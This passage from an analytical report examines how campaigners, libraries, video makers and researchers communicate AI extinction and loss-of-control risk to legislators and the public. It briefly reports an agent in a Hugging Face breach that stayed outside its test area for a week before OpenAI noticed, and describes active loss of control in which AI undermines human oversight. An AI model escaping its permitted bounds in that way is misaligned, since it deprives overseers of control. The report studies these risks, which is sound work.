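Her account does show why parliamentarians' understanding is worth checking. One assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky system, because "that is what boards are for". Others thought that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez could correct these beliefs only because they came up in conversation. She wants parliamentarians to be able to explain the issue in their own words, and asking them to do so would be a good test. A month after the briefings,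 ControlAI could ask a sample of them to explain loss of control and answer a question the briefing had not covered, then compare their answers with those of colleagues still waiting for a meeting.

### Whether the listeners heard one side

The main objection to these briefings is that they are persuasion. Two campaigners present the case for alarm to a parliamentarian who knows little about AI, then ask the parliamentarian to endorse it. García Martínez prepares answers to doubts but does not prepare a fair account of the doubters' case. She also draws lessons from sales and Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, although she insists that charm is not enough and that policymakers should understand the issue.

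ControlAI replies that lack of awareness is the bottleneck. Andrea writes that its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risks from superintelligence, and that governments will not pay for serious measures against a danger they barely know about. García Martínez adds that several of the people she met were used to hearing from technology companies about the benefits of AI, and were glad to hear about the risks.

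lgonza offers figures on this imbalance. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. lgonza cautions that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers. Nor are such meetings evidence of undue influence in themselves. A better comparison would count how often companies briefed the same backbenchers, but MPs do not have to disclose their meetings.

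The reply is convincing about parliamentarians' ignorance of AI. If four in five know it mainly as an occasional writing aid, they can learn a lot from a 45-minute conversation, and few other people were offering one. The reply is less convincing about whether they hear a balanced view, because a company lobbyist who praises AI's effect on growth does not explain why some researchers think extinction implausible. A parliamentarian could hear from both ControlAI and company lobbyists without ever hearing that argument.

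Andrea also counts conviction as part of "awareness". He argues that countries will not accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". By that definition, a peer who understood every step of the argument but concluded that the risk was small would still have an awareness gap. About half of the new contacts in lgonza's count did not sign, and some may have understood the briefing as well as those who signed.

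### The House of Lords Library's briefing

Peers who came to the debate on 8 January 2026 could also draw on a 15-minute read on loss of control prepared by the House of Lords Library, which provides impartial research to members of every party. Library researchers typically work on many subjects, so generalists probably wrote the briefing, but it carries no author's name and their background is no easier to check than García Martínez's.

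The Library distinguished two kinds of loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. In the active kind, the system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. ControlAI's pitch concentrates on the active kind, so a peer who had heard only the pitch might not have considered the passive kind.

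The Library wrote that experts agreed existing AI systems could not undermine human control, though some had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities involved. It said experts disagreed about when active loss of control would become a significant risk, "if ever", because nobody knew how quickly those abilities would develop or whether AI systems would use them. It also quoted a sentence from the AI Security Institute about relevant capabilities improving, but not the worst case that two peers read out later that month.

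The Library presented ControlAI's proposals alongside those of the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Center for AI Safety, without recommending any. This gave peers a range of options that a campaigner has little reason to offer. But it covered some opposing views only briefly. For example, it said only that there was debate about whether superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and cited an article in a footnote instead of explaining the sceptics' case.

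The Library also described ControlAI as "supported by over 100 parliamentarians" and, in the next sentence, mentioned its call for a ban. Both statements were true, but together they could give the impression that more than 100 parliamentarians wanted a ban, which the campaign statement had not asked for.

ControlAI's meetings had an advantage over a written briefing because ControlAI could correct a parliamentarian who assumed that company boards would prevent disaster. The Library's text was the better guide to experts' disagreements, so a parliamentarian would have benefited from reading it before meeting ControlAI.

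One of the Library's main claims, that AI systems could not undermine human control, was a fair summary of the evidence in January but soon became dated. The Hugging Face breach in July fell short of loss of control, but Ahmed reports that the agent was outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. In September, Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported calls in the Lords for emergency powers. A peer who repeated the Library's sentence that month without giving its date would have misled the House. The opening of ControlAI's pitch stayed accurate for longer, because the names on a 2023 statement are a matter of record.

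## Stories against expert information in emails to American state legislators

Nobody compared the parliamentarians who heard ControlAI's pitch with others who heard something different, so its signing rates cannot show which part of the pitch worked. Schiff and Schiff (2023) made that kind of comparison in the United States, in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021 the two researchers, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly assigned each office to get a story, expert information or neither. They registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

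### Six versions of an email

Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading non-partisan AI think tank and varied the content of the emails in three ways, which they describe in an article for the London School of Economics:

- Narrative: a story about AI. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.
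- Expert information: more neutral, factual material about AI, with fact sheets.
- Control: basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

Each kind of email had two versions, one stressing the economic and geopolitical side of AI and one stressing its social and ethical side. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

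Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control email, and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that narratives did just as well, because they had thought legislators might rely especially on technical information for a subject as complex as AI. The framing made no difference, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

### How large the effect was

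Both increases are relative to the control group's rate of engagement, which neither the abstract nor the article gives. Suppose each kind of content went to about 2,400 offices. If 5 per cent of the control offices engaged, that would be 120 offices, against about 154 for expert information and 161 for narratives. If 20 per cent engaged, the numbers would be 480, 614 and 643. The reported increase for narratives could therefore mean about 40 extra offices or about 160.

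*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 offices, or about 2 per cent, answered a survey sent to 7,355 state legislators that December. This figure can't replace the missing rate of engagement with the emails, which could have been much higher because clicking on a link takes less effort than filling in a survey.

The gap between 28 and 34 per cent is probably due to chance. With groups of 2,400, a gap that size would be statistically significant only if almost half of the control offices had engaged, which is unlikely for unsolicited email. This rough calculation agrees with Schiff and Schiff's conclusion that narratives were "just as effective" as expert information. The experiment does not show that stories work better than expert information, or that the two are exactly equal, since an experiment can miss a small difference.

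The control email was also a weak comparison because it described the think tank that sent it, while the others offered something to read about AI. The result shows that a substantive email gets more attention than one about the sender, whether the substance is a story or a fact sheet.

### What a click shows

This is encouraging for generalists, because it is easier to tell one story accurately than to write a sound technical fact sheet. But the experiment did not compare generalists with experts. Every email came from the same think tank, whose reputation may have helped the stories as much as the fact sheets. A volunteer who sent the story of Williams's arrest from a private address might have got fewer clicks.

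Neither story was about extinction, either. One was about something that had already happened to a named man, and the other was about a rivalry that legislators could read about in the news. A campaigner who warns of extinction has no past case to describe and must use a forecast or an incident that falls well short of extinction, such as the Hugging Face breach. Those stories might get as much attention, but this experiment didn't test them.

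In their article, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "just as persuasive" as expert information and suggest that stories help legislators "get up to speed quickly", but they measured neither persuasion nor learning. Someone can click on a story and close it after two lines, and an aide can attend a webinar without ever mentioning it to the legislator. Legislators usually have to pay attention to an issue before they change their position on it, but even one who reads every word may keep the same opinion.

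A story may also hold attention but change opinions no more than facts do. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with members of the public, narrative letters raised support for climate policy no more than a factual report did.

### Legislators since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the emails went out, so many recipients had probably never knowingly used an AI system that could write. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll said they used AI in their work. An email about AI is no longer a novelty, but legislators may still want explanations, since those polled were still unsure how to regulate it.

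Two of the original findings suggest where attention may be harder to win now. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, and there will be fewer such states as more pass laws. Offices in well-resourced legislatures also engaged more than those in legislatures with few staff and short sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information need it most. These comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the states could explain both findings.

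AI policy has also become more partisan. Jacobson and colleagues write that from 2019 to 2022 neither party owned the issue and legislators deferred to non-partisan experts. Since then, lobbying has become better coordinated and the parties have begun to divide over stronger regulation. They also point out that some attitudes to AI formed in polarised debates about policing and race. A Republican office might therefore react differently to the Williams story today than it did in 2021.

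Later research on policymakers and AI includes surveys, such as one by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) that asked local American officials for their views in 2022 and again in 2023. Surveys can show that opinions have changed but not which message would change them, so repeating the email experiment would be more useful.

### Briefings on pending bills

The best evidence on legislators' positions comes from a different subject, veterans' policy. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether briefing legislators on a bill makes them more likely to support it. Zelizer ran the test as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state. The legislators were part-time, with short sessions and few staff, and no committee specialised in veterans' affairs.

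Zelizer studied 16 bills on veterans' affairs and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each member, he picked four of the bills at random and briefed the member on them in a private meeting. This gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Every legislator was briefed on some bills and not on others, so a generally enthusiastic member could not distort the comparison. All 76 agreed to meet him, though one took her briefing by phone and another sent his assistant.

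Each bill had a one-page sheet covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped after 120 credit hours. Students training to be military officers had to take extra courses, which counted towards the limit, so they could lose two semesters of funding. The bill would have exempted those courses and cost the state more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators who each bill's sponsors were and that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

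He then checked which bills each member cosponsored, which means publicly signing on to a colleague's bill. Members cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills they had received no briefing on and 13.5 per cent of the bills they had been briefed on. This increase of 5.4 percentage points, or more than 60 per cent, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In Grossmann's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said that talking to 20 legislators about a bill convinced one to cosponsor it. Each meeting covered four bills, so he gained roughly one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings. The meetings took about 15 minutes, which makes this a good return on an intern's time.

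### Information or a reminder

The briefings seem to have told legislators something about what the bills would do, and not just reminded them that the bills existed. If the briefings had worked only as reminders, Zelizer would again have measured attention rather than support. He reasoned that legislators know about any bill that reaches the floor, so a reminder should have had no effect on those bills. But the effect was 5.8 percentage points for bills that reached the floor and 5.2 for the others. This is a fairly weak test, because only six bills reached the floor.

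One bill is a more direct test because it had a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticised. Of the legislators Zelizer had not briefed on the bill, 93 per cent voted for it, and support was about 17 points lower among those he had briefed. A reminder would not have lowered support. Zelizer warns that he singled out this bill after the fact and that it may not be typical, but he finds it reassuring that legislators paid attention to a flaw.

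However, the sponsor had corrected the error before asking for cosponsors in the floor debate. Some of the legislators who held back may have acted on a warning that was accurate when they heard it but out of date by the time of the vote. Anyone who briefs legislators on a bill should tell them when it changes.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Those with an average record of support cosponsored about twice as often after a briefing, 10.7 per cent of the time compared with 5.1 per cent without one. Briefings made little difference to legislators who rarely backed the sponsor. Zelizer treats this pattern with caution because he could not randomise legislators' leanings. If AI briefings work the same way, most legislators who sign on after one will already have been inclined to agree, and the briefing will have given them enough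 information to act on that inclination.

Many members shared an office suite, and some of the effect of briefing one member spread to the other. After repeating the experiment in 2016, Zelizer estimated in his dissertation that the effect on the officemate was nearly 80 per cent of the effect on the person briefed. In the podcast he put it at about 60 per cent. With either figure, it makes sense for a campaigner with little time to ask for an introduction to a colleague, as García Martínez did in London.

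All of this evidence concerns bills that few people disliked. Zelizer doubts that a one-page sheet would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as Obamacare. In 2021, AI policy was more like the veterans' bills he studied, obscure and not yet partisan. That may still be true of disclosure rules in some states, but it is not true of a ban on superintelligence.

### Who gives the briefing

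The effect of information can depend on who delivers it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The 2016 experiment was in the same Southern legislature and also concerned veterans' bills. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some members in person, and the caucus staffer briefed others with the same material. The campaigner knew the legislature well and met 22 of his 24 members, but his briefings had no detectable effect, while the staffer's raised support by about 4 points.

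This result is relevant to comparing generalists with experts because the staffer, Zelizer, was a political science student who had wanted an uncontroversial issue for his research, while the campaigner had first-hand experience of the subject. Camp and colleagues suggest that the non-partisan staffer was more credible because he had no cause to promote.

But the experiment was small. The staffer's effect was initially over 10 points and fell by more than half when the researchers adjusted for which bills he happened to be assigned. Only one person played each role, so Zelizer may simply have been better at briefings.

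In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed members of a well-resourced Northern legislature information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The information made no detectable difference to members' public support, and in the last experiment nobody tweeted. Several offices replied with form letters of thanks, and two staffers wrote back that their legislator had publicly supported the issue, so some offices had clearly seen the emails. A request to tweet is unusual, though, and a legislator could support the funding without tweeting.

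Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions when they took the legislators' staff to dinner to talk, but not when they had the same conversation in the capitol building.

Outside information can change legislators' votes. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. But Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from another field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. A poll such as the one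 ControlAI takes to its briefings will probably influence some legislators but have very little effect on others.

ControlAI is in much the same position as the veterans' campaigner, while the House of Lords Library is closer to the caucus staffer. Camp and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence about loss of control would carry more weight from the Library than from a campaigner. ControlAI does win many signatures, but they are for a general statement, which is easier for a legislator to support than a bill that carries a cost.

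## The 80,000 Hours video about the AI 2027 scenario

*We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) is a film about AI risk that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made for its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. It came out on 9 July 2025 and had 8.9 million views by late December. The film retells AI 2027, a specialist forecast in the form of a story. It remains on YouTube, although the forecasters have since changed their dates several times.

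### From forecast to film

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and for a time gave up most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Theirs can end in human extinction or, in the better outcome, in an unprecedented concentration of power. Five research appendices and computer simulations accompany the story. AI 2027 says that hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it.

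The group already had help reaching outsiders. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote some of its drafts and promoted its work on a popular podcast. *AI Futures Project*, a wiki page about the group, quotes him as saying that he was never its employee and that the podcast probably made him look more central than he was.

Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the film. He warns about loss of control, a race between developers and extreme concentration of power, and ends with steps viewers can take. The team wanted to show that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, could shape the coming decades and is not on track to go well. The team chose a story because it would give people a reason to watch even if they had never heard of the channel.

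Floyd is a borderline case of a generalist communicator. His colleagues say he understands the subject deeply and has formed his own views, and they think viewers notice this. But other people made the forecast, and he depended on them for the dates.

### The checks during production

The team made the film in about nine weeks. Choosing the topic took little time because the story already existed. The outline and script took three to four weeks, the shoot three days and the editing about four and a half weeks.

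The team usually has several chances to catch a mistake. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the script. Later the team sends out edited versions of the video for review, and a single round can bring more than 200 comments. If a technical point isn't clear, the presenter can record a new voice-over or reshoot the scene. The advisers also sign off before launch.

Such checks are good at catching a misquoted figure or a misreading of the scenario. They are less reliable when the script changes late, and the team was still rewriting it at the last minute. They are also unlikely to catch a mistake in the forecast if the reviewers share the forecasters' assumptions. The team's published account of its process does not name the advisers, so readers cannot tell whether any were sceptics.

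All of these checks happen before launch. Afterwards, according to the same account, the team spends days or weeks improving titles and thumbnails. The account does not mention any later review of whether a film's claims still hold.

### What the views cost

The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. In a retrospective on 24 December 2025, it reported 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch hours. The video took about $50,000 in direct spending and 450 hours of staff time, a total cost the team put at about $160,000, or roughly 11 cents per hour watched.

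The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29 per cent of the video. Many viewers therefore left long before Floyd described the steps they could take.

A second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views, although it had been online for about three months less. Each hour watched cost more than three times as much as it did for the first film. The team thinks the topic was a major reason for the first film's success, since the BBC World Service and another YouTuber also had unusually popular videos about AI 2027.

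The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are less likely to be in its target audience and may pay less attention. On those assumptions, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between about 33 cents and $33. The team considered even the higher figure reasonable compared with its other programmes.

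The team also admitted that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed anyone's behaviour. When a reader who works in animal advocacy asked what the team was trying to achieve, it replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure and did not know how much impact it was having. Ninety-seven per cent of the film's ratings were positive, but these reflect only the opinions of people who chose to rate it.

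Even if the film clearly changed a viewer's behaviour, people who accept everything in it could disagree about whether that was a success. One critic followed the film's links to the 80,000 Hours job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought that sending inexperienced people to work for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) could make things worse. 80,000 Hours replied that it does not list jobs at these companies that would advance AI's capabilities, and that it tries to choose jobs that contribute to safety.

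### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

Funders want to compare videos even if nobody knows their effects. Abramovitch and Chen (2025) proposed a measure for doing so in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds makers of AI safety videos, and writes in his introduction that he wanted better estimates of what this funding achieves.

The measure starts with the time people spent watching and multiplies it by three judgements of quality:

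Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world scores 1, and people with more influence, money or relevant talent score higher.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys it and how important it is. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, the video scores a quarter.
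- Qm is how far the message agrees with the evaluator's own values. It runs from 1 for the message the evaluator most wants to spread to −1 for its exact opposite.

For the AI 2027 film, the first three terms come to 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes. An evaluator who gave it 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would multiply those minutes by 2, to get 168 million quality-adjusted minutes. The film cost $160,000, so that is 1,050 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 per dollar, so the film would look outstanding. But an evaluator who used the same viewing figures and fidelity score, and gave it 1 for audience and 0.5 for alignment, would get about 130 per dollar, below that range.

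None of the three factors measures whether the film is accurate. Fidelity comes closest, but it depends on the evaluator's opinion of the video, not on a test of what viewers learned. The formula also does not account for when people watched, so an hour of viewing counts the same before and after a claim has gone out of date.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and short clips about AI safety, raised several objections in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post, the first being that some of the data were wrong. He said that the viewing time listed for his clips was about ten times too low and that he had spent $8,000, not $24,000. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 per dollar to 389. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to one podcast belonged to the whole channel, most of them to a few films about weapons and nuclear war. The podcast had about a million. Trazzi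 said he had warned Abramovitch and Chen about problems in the draft and suggested a delay, which they refused.

Abramovitch welcomed corrections and accepted that the podcast figure was very uncertain, but he rejected Trazzi's costs. He thought the right figure was $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks and put his own rate at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch argued that if unpaid time didn't count, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Counting unpaid time is reasonable for a funder who expects to pay for the work later, but it does not correct the viewing time, which Abramovitch had estimated from the number of views.

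Miles also disputed the figures for his own work. Abramovitch had put Miles's costs at $1 million, but Miles had received about $300,000, and the count left out the videos he made for another channel, Computerphile. Miles calculated that together these errors understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 12. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up.

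Trazzi's other main objection was to the quality scores. Abramovitch and Chen had given his YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2, while he gave it 2.7. He noted that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, whose channel had scored about 60 times higher than his. A podcast that had republished one of his interviews had scored 12 times higher.

Abramovitch replied that the scores were his own judgements and that readers should put in theirs. He defended Miles's high score by saying that he had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone had mentioned Miles first. He granted that the sample was biased because he had met most of these people in San Francisco. Inviting readers to choose their own weights is honest, but it makes the final ranking depend on their opinions as much as on the videos.

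Trazzi later suggested counting what viewers did. One small channel had asked its audience to email their representatives, and viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Such counts are better evidence of an effect than watch time, but they do not measure understanding.

Surveys would come closer to measuring what viewers learned. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works mainly through newspapers, surveys people exposed to its articles and videos. It reports that on average 22 per cent lastingly changed their minds about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. This measures opinion, but the same method could test knowledge. For example, 80,000 Hours could ask a sample of viewers what AI 2027 predicted.

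### A story without an argument

Matt Reardon criticised the film mainly for not making an argument, which would have given viewers reasons they could weigh. A viewer can follow every event in the story without learning why AI 2027 predicts such fast AI progress, or what evidence would count against that prediction.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, describes how narrative arguments in general can make a chain of events seem probable, or even inevitable, because the events fit together well. But each step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 11 per cent.

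This does not mean that the outcome is unlikely. AI could escape human control by many routes, and the chance that it does so by any of them may be much higher than the chance of the particular route in the film. AI 2027 does not claim that events will follow its script. But viewers need a reason beyond the story itself to think the danger is large.

The team argued in its defence that a film called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" would need viewers who already trusted the channel. One reader thought, on the contrary, that specific predictions require more trust than a general model with stated assumptions. Both may be right, because the team was talking about getting people to watch, while the reader was talking about giving them reasons to believe.

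Another critic listed caveats that he thought the film should have emphasised:

- The forecast rests heavily on its authors' own judgement.
- Some of its critics say that the authors' modelling choices largely determined the dates, whatever data went in.
- The forecast relied on figures from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, in skilled-human time, an AI model can complete. This length is called the model's time horizon, and other researchers dispute how far it can predict future abilities.
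- Many experts disagreed with the scenario's premises. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely that existing approaches would lead to AGI if developers simply scaled them up.

The disagreement was public before the film came out, though the survey does not show that the forecasters were wrong. The critic thought the film made it seem that most experts agreed with the scenario. The film's team says it succeeded partly because it cited serious researchers.

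### How the forecast moved

The title of AI 2027 is easy to misread. In April 2025, the year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, but their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks something has an even chance of having happened. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI would probably arrive after 2028. Anyone who finished the film believing that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027 had therefore misunderstood what they thought even in April 2025.

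The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI developer has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. An automated coder would be an important step towards superintelligence but still well short of it.

The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported the new model as showing a large delay, and on 27 January 2026 the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date based on the new medians, which exaggerated the change. They had also treated the date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the group had noted there that it used Lifland's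 assumptions.

A careful general reporter could have avoided these mistakes by asking one of the authors. But the group accepted part of the blame for the first, because it had not reported its old medians or new mode prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast. On 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo published a separate assessment of how AI 2027's predictions for 2025 had turned out, so a presenter could check the early part of the story against events.

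The forecast dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at mid 2028, well over a year earlier than he had said three months before. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A commenter on the update noted that the group's dates now lay between its original ones and those of late 2025. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out later than planned, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and said it was somewhat more confident in them.

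The film, which kept the original dates, was therefore further from the forecasters' views in January 2026 than in April. Only its dates became outdated, since every revision kept the general message that superintelligence might come soon.

Most people probably saw the film before the first of these published revisions. It had 8.9 million views before the new model came out, and by then the team could see that viewing had fallen sharply. Some of those viewers could still have seen a forecast that its authors no longer held, because the authors may have changed their minds some time before they published the model. Any views above 8.9 million on YouTube's public counter came later.

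A film is harder to correct than a web page because YouTube does not let a creator replace a published video at the same address. An update normally has to go in the description, a pinned comment or another film. Whoever writes one should be careful about giving a new date. A comment pinned in January 2026 saying that Kokotajlo now expected an automated coder in late 2029 would have been wrong by early April. It would be safer to explain that the authors revise their forecast every few months and link to the latest version. That would help new viewers, but most people who watched in 2025 would never see it.

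## SciShow's sponsored episode and paid video creators

80,000 Hours had to find an audience for its film on a new channel, but a campaign can also pay a presenter whom viewers already trust. ControlAI, the group that briefs British parliamentarians, did this in October 2025 by sponsoring *We've Lost Control of AI*, an episode of the YouTube science series SciShow. The presenter, Hank Green, has made educational videos for nearly 20 years. He counts as a generalist here because AI is one of many subjects he covers.

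A campaign has reason to pay creators because their videos can reach far more people than its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. The SciShow episode had 1.8 million, more than 200 times as many, and another paid collaboration had 1.6 million. ControlAI counts 14 videos with creators in 2025, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. It also counts over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, but these came from the whole campaign, and SciShow's viewers may have sent few of them.

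### Four claims in the episode

Carl Brown, who has worked in software since the 1980s, criticised the episode on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. In the source list for his video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he traces several of Green's claims to their origins.

- **AI and atomic power.** Green compared the development of AI with that of atomic power, and Brown answered with a timeline. Physicists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, six and a half years later. Researchers described the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s, so by that measure AI has been much slower. Someone who starts the clock at the release of ChatGPT will conclude the opposite. The comparison depends so heavily on the starting date that it is poor evidence for either side.
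- **The International Mathematical Olympiad.** OpenAI announced in July 2025 that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard in this contest for school pupils. Brown links to a report that the organisers rebuked the company. OpenAI had relied on its own graders, so caution about its result was reasonable. But the organisers did confirm a gold-medal score for a Google DeepMind model that month, so it was true that AI had reached the standard.
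- **A bioweapon test at Anthropic.** Green described a test from Anthropic's published evaluations of its Claude models. Brown points out that Anthropic had disabled the model's safeguards. A test of this kind measures what a model could help someone do. It does not show that the public version would help, or that the model disobeyed anyone, so it is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control.
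- **Nobody fully understands how AI works.** Green quoted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has a product to sell, but the International AI Safety Report supports him on this point. Brown disputes the essay. Engineers certainly know how to build and train a model, but they often can't explain why a trained model gave a particular answer.

A second critic, in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), objected to the choice of sources, naming Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI. In an earlier draft on the site, the critic had claimed that every point in the episode came from these three. That was an overstatement, since the Olympiad claim came from OpenAI. But adding OpenAI does little to widen the range, because two of the four organisations sell AI and the other two campaign on extinction risk. Neither critic mentions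 any source in the episode who doubted the danger.

Brown thinks Green should have quoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for international limits on AI. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Its signatories include Nobel laureates who did not sign the Statement on AI Risk, such as Jennifer Doudna and Joseph Stiglitz. Quoting it would have given viewers a fuller list of harms but not the sceptics' case, since the signatories also warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities.

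### The word "extinction"

The more serious charge in the fromjason.xyz essay is that Green read out the Statement on AI Risk almost word for word but dropped "extinction". The critic says the video's description left the word out too. According to rough notes at the end of the draft, Green paraphrased the first half of the statement as a warning about "addressing the risk of AI" and quoted only the second half.

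This account comes from one hostile critic, and Brown does not make the same complaint. He calls the statement "the Extinction one SciShow quotes", which identifies the document but does not show how Green read it.

If the account is right, Green made the signatories sound less alarmed than they were, because a "risk of AI" could be job losses or fraud. He also sent viewers to a campaign without fully describing its purpose, since the critic found "extinction" three times on the ControlAI page that the video linked to. The critic guesses that Green may have wanted to spare viewers anxiety, or to raise just enough concern to make them click, or that he was embarrassed. ControlAI does not generally avoid the word "extinction". Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, the script of another film that ControlAI helped to make, quotes the statement in full.

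The critic also made mistakes. Green correctly said that the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk included Nobel Prize winners. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the next year. The essay denies that several Nobel laureates signed the statement, and it treats the Red Lines appeal as the original document, although the appeal came out more than two years later.

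### Disclosure and Green's reply

ControlAI was open about its part in the episode. It announced the partnership on 31 October 2025, and Green recommended the group to viewers at the end of the video. The fromjason.xyz essay objects that "The video itself is the advertisement." Sponsors usually just buy a slot in a video that the channel would have made anyway.

SciShow has also worked this way with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The description of *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* discloses the partnership and links to a list of sources, which helps viewers who want to check the facts. But viewers cannot learn from a sponsor's name who chose the topic or approved the script. Rational Animations gave more detail about its film, saying that one of its writers worked on the script with ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti,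 and that ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. Neither critic establishes whether ControlAI had as much influence over SciShow's script.

Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants to expose his viewers to a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He said he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he was an optimist and took all these positions seriously.

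His personal channel may well offer a wider range of views, but someone who watched only the SciShow episode would not have heard them. The reply is also awkward for ControlAI, which paid for the trust viewers place in Green, because he doubts its central claim. Green can consistently think that loss of control deserves attention and that extinction is unlikely, but viewers would have understood the episode better if he had said so in it.

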